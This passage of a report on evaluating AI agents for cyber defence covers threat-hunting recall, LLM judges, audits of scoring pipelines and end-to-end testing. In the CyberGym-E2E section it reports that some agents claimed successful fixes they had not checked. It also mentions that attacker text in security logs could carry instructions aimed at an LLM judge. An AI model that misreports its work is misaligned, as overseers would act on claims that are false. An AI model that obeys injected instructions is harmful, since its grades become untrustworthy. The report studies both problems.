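Time doesn't appear in the formulas either. In the invented case, an agent that noticed the stolen key at 02:50 could have prevented the login to the database server, but one that noticed it hours later would have the same recall. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for investigating long, multi-step intrusions, two harnesses running the same model both covered 29.6% of the attackers' actions, but one took a median of 8.4 minutes and the other 4.1.

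The simplest remedy is to publish more than one number. The AI Cyber Index, which the security company GreyNoise launched in November 2026 with results for 46 models, reports time, cost and refusals alongside task performance. But the time an agent spends on a recording measures only how fast it works, not how much damage an attacker would have done in the meantime.

### Hunting without hints

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) applies event-level recall to threat hunting, and agents score very low. It takes 106 procedures, covering 86 ATT&CK sub-techniques, from a public collection of recordings of real attack techniques on Windows machines. A simulator shifts the times and disguises the names in the recordings so that a model can't rely on having seen the originals. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 raw log records, with no alert to start from and no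 guiding questions.

The agent searches the database with SQL and submits the exact timestamp of each event it considers malicious. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that each agent received a threat briefing and could make 50 queries. Reading even the smallest database in full would require 1,500 records per query, so the agent must decide what to look for.

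Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 simulated campaigns, which together covered 105 of the procedures. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events, and no run by any model found them all. To pass, a model needed a recall of at least 50% on every ATT&CK tactic, which the paper calls "the minimum bar for unsupervised SOC deployment". Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none. (The paper counts 12 tactics when it describes the recordings and 13 when it gives the results.)

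The bar has an advantage over an overall average because a strong result on one tactic can't make up for missing another. In the invented SSH case, the agent that flagged only failed logins would score zero on Persistence (the crontab line) and fail. But the 50% figure is a judgement about what a SOC could tolerate. It also applies only to recall, so on its own it would pass an agent that flagged every record in the database.

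A larger test, also published in April 2026, covered 11 models and more than 880 runs, and again no model passed, according to Black Hat MEA. Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the malicious events at an average cost of $17.98 per run. GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19. Some models stopped before using all their queries, apparently because they treated the task as finished. An all-or-nothing score would be zero for any of these runs that missed events, but it wouldn't show that stopping early contributed to the failure.

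The same test also gave Opus 4.6 a second score ten times as high. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the model detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. Its best result was 63% on Resource Development (preparing tools and infrastructure), and it detected only 25% on Collection (gathering data to steal).

Two things could explain why the same work scored both 46% and 4.49%. An average over tactics gives a tactic with ten events the same weight as one with ten thousand, so the model may have done well on the small tactics and missed most events in the large ones. Or the per-tactic score may count something coarser than events, such as whether the agent found any evidence of a procedure.

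The authors have a commercial interest in the result. Kumar is the founder and chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security teams. In its announcement, the company argues that language models need a "sophisticated harness" to defend a network, and says it reaches 95% accuracy in its customers' systems using some of the techniques it recommends. That figure doesn't come from the benchmark, so it can't be compared with the 3.8%. The models also ran in a simple loop of thinking and querying, so the scores reflect the models more than what a well-built agent could do. The low scores may still be right, but they are harder for others to check because Chona and colleagues offer the complete benchmark and the records of the agents' hunts only on request.

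The Simbian benchmark tests only defence, and a low score on it can't be compared with a high score on a different test of attacking. It therefore can't establish Kumar's conclusion, in MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*, that defence is harder than attack. Kumar's explanation is plausible: an attacker has a clear target, while a defender has partial trails at best.

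### Does an analyst need every event?

An agent with a recall of 3.8% may still have found evidence of every step of the attack, because recall counts records rather than steps. If it found one record in 26 for each step, its report could describe the attack well. An agent that found every record of one minor step and nothing else could get the same score, and its report would be nearly useless.

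The answer key adds to the difficulty because Chona and colleagues derived it from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a public format that works across security products. Volunteers write and share these rules, and keep revising them to reduce false alarms. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), a paper on a language model for writing such rules, collected 3,635 of them from the main public repository, of which only 130 came from its threat-hunting section. Such a key can therefore omit malicious events that no rule covers. If it contains only events that the rules match, an ordinary program running the same rules would find them all without a language model. The benchmark is still a fair test of whether an agent can search without being told the rules, but it measures agreement with those rules, which isn't quite the same as finding the attack.

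Wang, Li and colleagues (not the Wang and colleagues who built SecRespond) give credit for identifying attacker actions instead of events. They hid 56 reconstructed attacks among 16.4 million log records, less than 0.07% of which belong to an attack. The agent writes a report that cites records for each action it attributes to the attacker. An action counts as covered when the cited records are enough to establish it.

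For example, one record may show that a process created a file but identify the process only by a number, and a second record may link that number to a program. The report has to cite both. To show that a program repeatedly contacted a web address, the report can cite just three requests, made at fairly regular intervals over at least a minute, and citing more adds no credit.

This approach avoids two errors. Of the actions that the full logs can support, 70.1% need at least two records, so a rule that accepted any single match would often give credit for insufficient evidence. More than one set of records would be sufficient for 63.4% of these actions, so requiring every record would penalise an agent for leaving out redundant ones. Wang, Li and colleagues measured the first effect by scoring the same reports twice. GPT-5.5 covered 41.4% of the actions when it had to cite sufficient evidence,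 and 50.7% when any related record was enough.

The choice of threshold also changed which model did best. Overall, GPT-6-Astra covered 48.2% of the actions and GPT-5.6-Sol 42.1%. In the 43 investigations with at least three actions to find, Astra covered half or more of them 44.2% of the time, against 25.6% for Sol. But Sol covered every action in 4.7% of these investigations and Astra never did, so an all-or-nothing rule would put Sol first. Because this reversal depends on only two investigations, complete successes are too rare here to be a good basis for ranking the models.

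Scoring actions seems better for most of an analyst's work. The analyst needs to know which machines and accounts the attacker reached, how the attacker got in and what is still running, with enough evidence to check each point. Some work requires every event, such as listing which customer records an intruder opened, because any customer missing from the list may not be warned. A benchmark for that work should use event-level recall, but only over the relevant records.

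The scoring of actions checks which records a report cites but not what the report says about them, so an agent could cite exactly the right records and still blame the wrong program.

Newer models may also do better at hunting than the published Cyber Defense Benchmark scores suggest, because those scores date from April 2026 and don't cover models released since then. In APTInvestBench, GPT-6-Astra's searches returned sufficient evidence for 75.5% of the actions, although its reports cited sufficient evidence for only 48.2%. The two benchmarks are only loosely comparable, because agents in APTInvestBench start with three leads, one of them real, and don't have to flag every event.

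### Exact matching and LLM judges

A real investigation usually ends in a written report, and two correct reports may share so little wording that they are hard to grade against an answer key. Designers can avoid this problem by making the agent fill in fixed fields. AuditBench uses fields for details such as the time of an event, the name of a stolen file or the technique an attacker used to keep access, and a program compares each field with the answer key. The same output always gets the same score, and anyone can see why an answer failed.

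Exact matching is reliable only if the answer key is accurate, however. For part of AuditBench, the researchers relied on an official timeline of the recorded attacks, but its times often differed by seconds from those in the logs. Exact matching would have marked correct answers wrong if they had copied those times into the key, so three researchers used details such as file names and process numbers to find the right log lines.

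Matching can be too lenient as well. *Beyond Success Rate* accepts an answer to a CTF challenge if the correct secret string appears anywhere in the answer. This is safe when the string is long and hard to guess. If a benchmark applied the same rule to a question about which address an attacker guessed the password from, an agent could score by listing every address in the log.

An LLM judge can grade answers that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate. It can recognise that "a cron job restarts the miner" and "the malware survives through a scheduled task" describe the same finding, and assess whether a repair plan makes sense. It can also make errors that a matching program can't. A judge that sees only the report may accept a confident claim that the logs contradict. Judges can favour longer answers, or answers in the style of their own model family, and a new version of the judge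 may grade an old report differently. Security reports carry an extra risk because they often quote text written by an attacker, which could contain instructions to the judge.

Missing grades are a less obvious problem. *Sigma-Hunter* uses a judge to assess the detection rules that models write, but averages only the outputs that received a grade. An output gets no grade if the model failed to produce a rule that could be scored or if the judge's reply was unreadable, so the number of graded outputs differs between models. If a model produced usable rules for only 100 of the 188 rule-writing tasks and these averaged 80%, its published score would be 80%. Counting the 88 failures as zero would lower it to 43%.

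To find out whether a judge is reliable, researchers can have human experts grade a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's grades. The simplest measure is the share of answers on which they agree, but this can be misleading when most answers pass. Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 90 answers out of 100, and agree on 90 of the 100 grades. If each had handed out the same number of passes at random, they would still have agreed 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

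kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 90% agreement is much less impressive here than it sounds. The direction of the errors also matters, because a judge that passes bad repair plans is more dangerous than one that fails good ones, even if their kappas are the same.

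Several judges can be compared with each other in the same way. Using three judges, as SecRespond does, reduces the effect of an odd decision by any one of them. But agreement among judges shows only that they are consistent. If all three wrongly count killing the miner as enough, they will still agree, so a sample of expert grades is still necessary.

A benchmark can score some kinds of output by running them, which avoids both judges and fixed wording. GreyNoise asks models to write detection rules, runs them on recorded data and compares the results with its labels. Two rules with different wording get the same result if they catch the same traffic. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) uses an accuracy measure that combines a rule's precision with the number of real attacks that only that rule detects, so a precise rule gains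 less if it only repeats what others catch. Running the output works well for rules and repair scripts, but it can't show whether a written explanation is right.

Benchmark designers who score by program must still choose how to combine repeated runs. *Cyber Model Arena*, from the security company Wiz, uses no LLM judges, but runs each challenge three times and keeps the best result. An agent that solves a challenge in half of its attempts would succeed at least once in three tries 87.5% of the time. *Beyond Success Rate* averages its three runs, which would give the same agent 50%. The average is a better guide for a company that plans to run the agent once on each alert.

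## Do benchmarks that test the same skill rank models alike?

A company choosing a model can accept a score of 80% on one benchmark and 40% on another, as long as both rank the same model first. Researchers have checked whether benchmarks agree on rankings for question-answering tests, but hardly at all for agents. The main evidence is an audit, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026), which ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks.

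GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are commercial models. Four of the others are general-purpose models with public weights, and four had extra training for security work. The tasks include recalling facts, rating the severity of vulnerabilities and working out from a report which group carried out an attack. The benchmarks include CTIBench and AthenaBench, the threat-intelligence tests mentioned earlier. Although the benchmarks share a subject, they don't all test the same skill. In four of them, more than 95% of the questions test factual recall, while in AthenaBench more than 95% call for analysis.

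### A score as the output of a pipeline

Berriche and colleagues describe a score as the output of five stages, each of which works on the result of the one before:

score = aggregation(extraction(inference(model, prompt(dataset))))

A benchmark might test whether a model can identify the type of a software flaw from its description. The dataset holds the description and the correct answer. The prompt adds instructions, such as "give only the code on the last line". During inference, the model writes its response under settings such as a maximum length. Extraction finds the answer in that response and marks it, and aggregation combines the marks into a score.

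A fault at any stage affects everything after it. One question in RedSage-Bench, the largest of the eight benchmarks, asks for the total length of a network packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer key lists 60 bytes, so a model that correctly answers 52 is marked wrong.

The audit covers nine settings for each benchmark, 72 in all. For 44 of them, the documentation omits the setting or conflicts with the released code. Two teams could therefore follow the same paper and run different tests.

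Berriche and colleagues measure the effect of a setting in one of two ways. Re-scoring keeps the model's stored responses and changes only how the software reads, marks or combines them, so any change in the score must come from those steps. Re-generation means running the model again, which is necessary when the setting affects the responses themselves, such as a new prompt or a longer limit. The change in score then includes the effect of everything the model does differently under the new setting, and may also include the effect of an update by the company hosting the model between the two runs.

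### Misleading scores

The largest loss at the inference stage came from a stop sequence, a piece of text that makes the software cut off the model's output. RedSage-Bench uses a line break, which works well for a model that replies with a single letter. But Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off at a line break in the reasoning, found no answer and marked the question wrong. This happened throughout the benchmark, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues had to generate new responses because the original ones contained no answers to recover. They let the model finish, gave it enough room to complete its reasoning and removed the reasoning before marking, which raised the score to 85.9%.

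GPT-5.4 had a similar problem on another benchmark, SecEval, which limits answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words). The service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The software graded the error messages as answers, and some happened to contain the right letters, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

A perfect score can be just as misleading. One CTIBench task gives the model 1,000 descriptions of vulnerabilities and asks for the matching entry in CWE, a public list of types of software weakness. Gemma-4 mostly produced text with no CWE code in it, including one number repeated over and over. The software could read only two of its answers, and both were right. CTIBench leaves unreadable answers out of the calculation:

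correct ÷ readable = 2 ÷ 2 = 100%

correct ÷ all questions = 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%

Both lines score the same responses, so the difference comes from the scoring alone. The choice of scoring moves Gemma-4 from first to last among the ten models. Neither result is a good measure of its knowledge of software flaws. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with corrected settings, Gemma-4 scored 70.9% and came fifth.

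Scores can also mislead when two benchmarks report the same kind of result in opposite directions. CTIBench and AthenaBench both ask models to rate vulnerabilities using CVSS, a public standard that turns facts about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, into a severity from 0 to 10. CTIBench reports the average distance between the model's rating and the correct one, so lower is better. AthenaBench converts the same distance into a percentage, so higher is better:

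AthenaBench score = 100 × (1 − average error ÷ 7.7), with a minimum of 0

A model with an average error of 0.77 would score 0.77 on CTIBench and 90% on AthenaBench. A worse model, with an average error of 1.54, would score 1.54 and 80%. Sorting both sets of results from highest to lowest would therefore put the worse model first on CTIBench. Converting one score into the other requires the number 7.7, which appears in a settings file but not in AthenaBench's paper.

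Converting an error into a percentage doesn't change which model has the smaller error, so this mismatch doesn't explain the differences of up to five places between the two rankings that Berriche and colleagues connect with it. Even when both rankings run from best to worst, RedSage-Qwen3, a security-trained model, is third on CTIBench's severity task and eighth on AthenaBench's. Other differences must be responsible, such as the questions or the treatment of unreadable answers. AthenaBench leaves unreadable answers out of its severity score, which gave Gemma-4 85.4%. When Berriche and colleagues counted them as the largest possible error, Gemma-4's score fell to 0.0%.

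### How far similar tasks agree

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree by comparing every pair of models. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D, and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Four of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings, because both place A and B ahead of C and D. The other two pairs, A and B, and C and D, are reversed.

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs = (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33

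Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. It is 0 when the two benchmarks rank as many pairs of models in the same order as in opposite orders. The audit uses tau-b, which adjusts for ties.

Berriche and colleagues report a tau of 0.29 between the model rankings on the severity tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench. Ten models make 45 pairs, so without ties the two tasks rank about 29 pairs in the same order and about 16 in the opposite order. Both benchmarks also include a task where models name the group behind an attack. The tau for those tasks is 0.24, or about 28 pairs in the same order and 17 in the opposite order. Random rankings would match on about 22 or 23 pairs, so these rankings are only slightly more alike than unrelated ones.

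Differences in scoring rules probably explain part of the disagreement between CTIBench and AthenaBench on identifying attackers. CTIBench's lenient rule gives credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench accepts only the correct one. For example, the lenient rule accepted Llama-3.3's answer of "Transparent Tribe" for an attack by SideCopy, a related group. Llama-3.3 scored 70% under that rule, 44% under CTIBench's strict rule and 0% on AthenaBench.

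Chance also affects the rankings, because the attacker tasks have only 50 questions in CTIBench and 100 in AthenaBench. One answer changes a CTIBench score by two points, which can be enough to swap two models' ranks. Berriche and colleagues also warn that with ten models, a small tau may not be distinguishable from zero.

The published tau of 0.29 for severity is uncertain, because ranking the models by the original scores printed in the audit gives a tau of about 0.58, with 35 of the 45 pairs in the same order. The audit uses several versions of its scores, which may explain the difference. The same check on the attacker tasks gives about 0.20, close to the published figure. The evidence for weak agreement is therefore more consistent for naming attackers than for rating severity.

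Tasks with similar questions tend to rank models more alike than tasks with dissimilar questions. Berriche and colleagues compared question similarity with ranking similarity across all 253 pairs of tasks and found a correlation of 0.516. Similar content therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in how closely the rankings agree.

### Why one pattern can explain 95% of the variance

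Another result in the audit seems to contradict this. Principal component analysis looks for the pattern that accounts for the most variation in a table of numbers. In the audit's table of 23 tasks and 10 models, a single pattern accounts for 95.25% of the variance. Berriche and colleagues conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, so researchers may learn little from adding more.

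The two results can both be true, because variance depends on the size of the differences between scores and tau depends only on their order. Suppose the four models in the earlier example had these scores:

| Model | One benchmark | The other benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 88% |
| B | 88% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 38% |
| D | 38% | 40% |

A single component accounts for 99.8% of the variance because nearly all of it comes from the wide gap between the top two models and the bottom two. Yet the tau is only 0.33. Both benchmarks rank A and D in the same order, but they disagree on A and B. Companies are more likely to be choosing between models like A and B, because they seldom shortlist a model that is 50 points behind.

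The 95.25% may simply reflect that some tasks are hard for every model. The audit describes a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and standardises each column. Under the corrected settings, all the models scored between 0% and 8.3% on CTIBench's task of finding ATT&CK techniques in a text, and between 80.7% and 93.6% on RedSage-Bench's questions about practical skills. Scores in every column therefore rise and fall on the same tasks, whichever model leads on a particular task. If the component captures this pattern, it provides little evidence about whether the tasks rank models alike, and doesn't show that any of them are redundant.

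### What a common harness changed

Berriche and colleagues built a common harness, Sayf-Eval, to find out how far rankings depend on these settings. The harness keeps each benchmark's questions and answer key but applies the same rules to all eight wherever the tasks allow. For example, unreadable answers count as wrong, and an LLM judge picks out each model's final answer and marks it. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark, nine of the ten in all.

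The table compares the original ranking with the new one. Like tau, Spearman's rho measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, but it gives more weight to large changes in rank.

| Benchmark | Questions | Spearman's rho | Largest move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-CS | 100 | −0.47 | Primus-Nemotron, down 7 |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 0.03 | Gemma-4, up 7 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 0.42 | Gemma-4, up 7 |
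| SecBench | 661 | 0.50 | Gemma-4, up 6 |
| CTIBench | 4,610 | 0.64 | GPT-OSS, down 5 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | 0.65 | Gemma-4 and Primus-Nemotron, up 4; Foundation-Sec, down 4 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 0.71 | Gemma-4, up 5 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 0.73 | Gemma-4, up 5 |

Gemma-4's scores rose on all eight benchmarks, largely because the original software had often failed to get a usable answer from it. CyberMetric's prompt specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X itself on 404 of the 500 questions and scored 4.0%. With a clearer instruction, it scored 95.2%.

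All four security-trained models fell three to seven places on MMLU-CS, the computer-security part of a widely used general test. A company that had chosen one of them for its original rank would have been relying partly on the test's settings.

The RedSage-Bench row understates how much a bad setting can affect the ranking. Its "original" ranking already uses the answers Qwen3.6 gave after the line-break problem was removed, so the model rises only one place, from fourth to third. It would have risen seven places if the original ranking had used its score of 0.0%.

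The choice of questions doesn't explain these shifts. Berriche and colleagues ranked the models again on each of 5,000 random samples of the questions, and every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They didn't run the models repeatedly, so the test doesn't cover random variation in the answers.

The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested, which is one reason for suspicion. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers from the nine models other than itself, including GPT-5.4, the two judges agreed 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.4's score was only 0.22 points higher when it marked its own answers than when Claude did. The change of marker also did not cause most of the reordering. On five of the eight benchmarks, changes in how the models produced their answers affected the ranking more than changes in how the software read them.

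The new rankings still depend on how answers are marked. In a multiple-choice test, the software can mark the letter that a model writes, or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each letter. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% for written answers and 86.6% by probability, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%. Sayf-Eval marks written answers, which seems closer to how people use a model, but Berriche and colleagues accept that either method is defensible. They present the harness as a tool for finding such effects, and recommend that every benchmark publish its full settings.

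### What agent benchmarks show

All eight benchmarks in the audit test question answering, and none requires a model to search for evidence with tools, so the audit can't show how much the same faults affect agents. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, by the security software vendor SentinelOne, similarly criticises CyberSOCEval for not testing whether a model can triage several alerts or decide when to escalate. Agents are also harder to audit. Researchers can re-score an agent's stored report, but they must run the agent again if they change its tools or budget, because each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one.

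The available agent results show how far apart two scores for one model can be. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly flagged 3.8% of malicious events on the Cyber Defense Benchmark, and scored 78.2% for detection on SecRespond. The attacks differ, and so does nearly everything else about the tests:

- Wang and colleagues give the agent a security product's alerts, which 30–40% of the attacker's actions can trigger. Chona and colleagues give it no alert to start from.
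- In SecRespond the agent examines a disk from a command line, using an existing harness called OpenCode. In the Cyber Defense Benchmark it sends database queries about Windows logs in a simple loop.
- SecRespond's LLM judges give partial credit for each finding. The Cyber Defense Benchmark requires the exact time of every malicious event.

Any of these differences could produce a large gap, and two scores aren't enough to tell which one did. Wang and colleagues' results offer some clues about the effect of the alerts, because they also scored a conventional scanner with no agent. It earned 43.6% of the detection points for malicious files, processes and network addresses, but only 2.1% for the mechanisms that attackers leave behind to keep their access. Opus 4.6 earned 86.0% and 72.1% respectively. The product's findings may therefore have helped the agent find the files and processes, but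 the agent had to find most of the attackers' access mechanisms itself.

The counting method may matter just as much, since Opus 4.6 received two scores in Simbian's larger test that differed tenfold. But this evidence isn't enough to explain the results, because the effects can depend on one another. For example, an alert about a suspicious file helps an agent more if it can open the file than if it can only query logs. To measure the effect of the alerts, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same attacks with and without alerts, keeping the tools and scoring unchanged.

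The two tests' rankings of models may be more similar than their scores. Both include Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, and Opus 4.6 comes first of the four in each. That is weak evidence, since the same model would come first in two unrelated tests of four models a quarter of the time.

Benchmarks can also use the same name for different measures, so their scores aren't comparable. Agents in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for investigating attacks that leave few traces, reached an event recall of 89–97%. *LEGION* uses the term for how much of the attack an investigation covered, while Chona and colleagues count the events that an agent explicitly flagged.

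No published study appears to have run the same agents on several defensive benchmarks, so agents have no equivalent of the audit's tau. *Beyond Success Rate* comes close, but it pairs one defensive benchmark with an offensive one. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, collects results from many security tests, including SOC triage and incident investigation. The tests use different metrics, from completed subtasks to classification accuracy, and some models lack results on some tests, so the collection doesn't yield a single ranking.

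## What does end-to-end grading measure that testing separate skills does not?

The work on the invented SSH intrusion has four stages. The agent decides that the alerts are real, works out what the attacker did on the web server, finds the login to the database server, and shuts the attacker out of both machines. In a component-level test of the last stage, the agent would be given a correct account of the first three, while in an end-to-end test it would have to act on whatever it had found itself.

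### From stage scores to an overall score

Let S1 to S4 stand for success at each stage, and let P(S2 | S1) be the probability of success at the second stage in cases where the agent succeeded at the first. The probability of success at all four is then:

P(all four) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × P(S4 | S1, S2, S3)

This formula holds whether or not the failures are related. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) uses a three-stage version for a system that finds and explains flaws in program code. The paper warns that a high score with correct inputs doesn't imply a high score with the system's own earlier outputs as inputs. The formula uses the score with the system's own outputs, which component tests don't measure because they supply correct inputs.

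If the two were equal, at 90% for every stage, the agent would complete 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65.6% of incidents. If it also caught and corrected half of its errors, it would succeed at each stage 95% of the time and complete 81.5% of incidents.

A wrong early theory has the opposite effect. Suppose the agent correctly reports that somebody guessed the password, but also decides that the attacker only wanted to mine cryptocurrency. It passes the first stage but has little reason to check the private key. If theories like this cut the success rate at each later stage to 75%, the agent would complete 38.0% of incidents.

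Even the success rate of each stage within the full task doesn't determine how often the agent completes the whole task. If the agent succeeds at each of the four stages in 90% of a set of incidents, it could complete anywhere from 60% of them, if no incident has more than one failure, to 90%, if all the failures fall on the same hard incidents.

Small differences in reliability matter more as tasks get longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to a chosen level. They assume that every step is equally reliable, that failures are independent and that the model never corrects itself:

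number of steps = ln(chosen level) ÷ ln(success rate per step)

An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps, and at 99% per step it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps. A nine-point gain on a component test can therefore mean that an agent completes tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

### What happens after an early mistake

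Real agents don't fit those assumptions well, as Sinha and colleagues' own experiments show. They had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, and they inserted errors into the record of earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often a model got the hundredth turn wrong. This happened with larger models too, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Agents built on reasoning models may therefore have less of this problem. A wrong theory about an attack could still be harder to correct than a wrong sum, because it influences what the agent looks at next.

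An agent recovers from an early error more easily when it can go back to the original evidence. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, divided maths problems into four stages and planted a wrong intermediate result in the first. When later stages received only the output of the stage before, three of the four small models kept 23–37% of the accuracy they had without the planted error. When later stages also received the original problem, those models kept 69–71%. The planted error had no detectable effect on the fourth model.

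In an incident, the logs and disks correspond to the original problem. An agent that still has access to them can discover that its first theory was wrong, while an agent working from another agent's summary may have no way to tell. Intrusions are much messier than maths problems, so the size of the effect may be different.

Le and Huynh tested a system on the same cases with supplied evidence and with evidence it found itself. In their system, one model flags a suspicious function, a second picks out the faulty line and a third explains the flaw. Two people rated the third model's explanations of 50 flaws. Explanations based on the correct line and flaw type were better supported by the code than those based on the second model's choice of line. Adding the first model's guess at the flaw type did not help. The third model could use good evidence, but the earlier models often failed to provide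 it. Even with correct evidence, the third model frequently made unsupported claims.

Le and Huynh distinguish these problems from a fault in the handover, where one stage passes on a guess without marking it as uncertain. In the invented case, a triage agent might rate a forgetful employee as the probable cause of the failed logins but record only "employee error". The next agent would then treat the guess as a fact. Testing the two agents separately would not detect this, because the fault lies in the information passed between them.

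### Decisions and side effects

Component tests also remove some of the hardest decisions. The agent doesn't have to choose what to investigate if the test supplies the relevant network traffic, and it doesn't have to decide when to stop if the test is a fixed list of questions. In the invented case, the miner and the crontab line explain the EDR alert and give the attacker a plausible motive, so an agent could reasonably stop there and miss the stolen key.

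A test of one repair can miss the damage that the repair does elsewhere. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches in which two teams of agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4, each defended a server and attacked the other's. The defending agents fixed at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of the 46 defences. They did so while keeping every service fully available in only 23.9% of defences, and did both while also keeping the attacker out in 15.2%.

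Some of the lost availability came from changes unrelated to the vulnerability, such as edits to the SSH settings. A test that checked only the repair would have counted these cases as successes. The model is old and each match lasted only 15 minutes, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the drop shows how much scores can depend on the definition of success.

### CyberGym-E2E: one skill against the full task

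Software repair offers a much larger comparison between a component test and an end-to-end test. The abstract of *CyberGym-E2E* describes 615 known vulnerabilities in 120 open-source projects, and the benchmark has since grown to 920 in 139. All involve memory errors in C or C++ programs. The median project has more than 600,000 lines of code.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests each agent in two ways. In the repair-only test, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and a log of the crash, and has to write a fix. In the full task, it receives only the code and the tools to build it. It has to find a vulnerability, demonstrate it with an input that causes a crash, and fix it. Software checks that the input causes a crash, that the fix prevents the crash, and that the project's own tests still pass. Any vulnerability counts, not only the one on record. Each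 attempt is limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

The table's last column is the full-task rate divided by the demonstration rate. It shows how often an agent fixed a vulnerability it had found itself.

| Model and harness | Tasks | Repair only | Full task: demonstrated | Full task: demonstrated and fixed | Own findings fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 19.2% | 77% |
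| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 10.6% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 615 | 68.9% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 615 | 77.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 920 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 920 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 920 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 92% |
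| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 920 | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 94% |

For every model, finding and demonstrating a vulnerability was much harder than fixing one. The repair-only test also poorly predicted which model would do best on the full task. Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5.2-Codex by almost 24 points on repair, but the two scored nearly the same on the full task. The three newer models were within about 4 points of each other on repair under the normal cost limit, but 28 points apart on the full task.

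Part of that gap comes from the price of the models. More than half of Opus 4.5's attempts reached the cost limit, and removing the limit raised its full-task score from 19.2% to 34.1%. Opus 4.6 improved even more, as the last row shows. An end-to-end score with a cost limit therefore reflects both the model's ability and how much work the budget buys.

Multiplying component scores together can overestimate or underestimate the full-task score. For Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, multiplying the demonstration rate by the repair-only rate predicts a full-task score of 14.0%, but the actual score was 10.6%. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation predicts 59.1%, but the actual score was 65.9%. GPT-5.4 may have done better than predicted because the vulnerabilities it found were also easier to fix. Sonnet 4.5 may have done worse because it used up most of its budget on the search. Shi and colleagues don't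 test either explanation.

They also read 200 attempts by Opus 4.5 to see how agents fail. In some, the agent found the right region of code but couldn't trace how an input would reach the flaw. In others, it filled its context with long files, gave up after a few wrong guesses, or reported a successful fix it hadn't checked.

When an attempt failed, Shi and colleagues let the agent start again with a summary of what it had done and why it had failed. This raised Opus 4.5's score, without the cost limit, from 34.1% to 41.2%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. Without that guidance, agents tended to repeat their mistakes.

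### How far software repair resembles incident response

A model that handles a well-defined problem may still fail to find the problem, and this general lesson probably carries over. ALERT-BENCH found a similar failure with alerts, where agents that had to search for their own evidence dismissed real attacks.

The percentages from CyberGym-E2E don't carry over to incident response. An agent in CyberGym-E2E can run a program to check whether its input causes a crash and whether its fix works, and it can try again as often as its budget allows. An incident has no equivalent signal that the investigation is complete. If the agent in the invented case never checks the database server, no crash will reveal the omission. Agents responding to incidents should therefore find it harder to notice and correct their errors.

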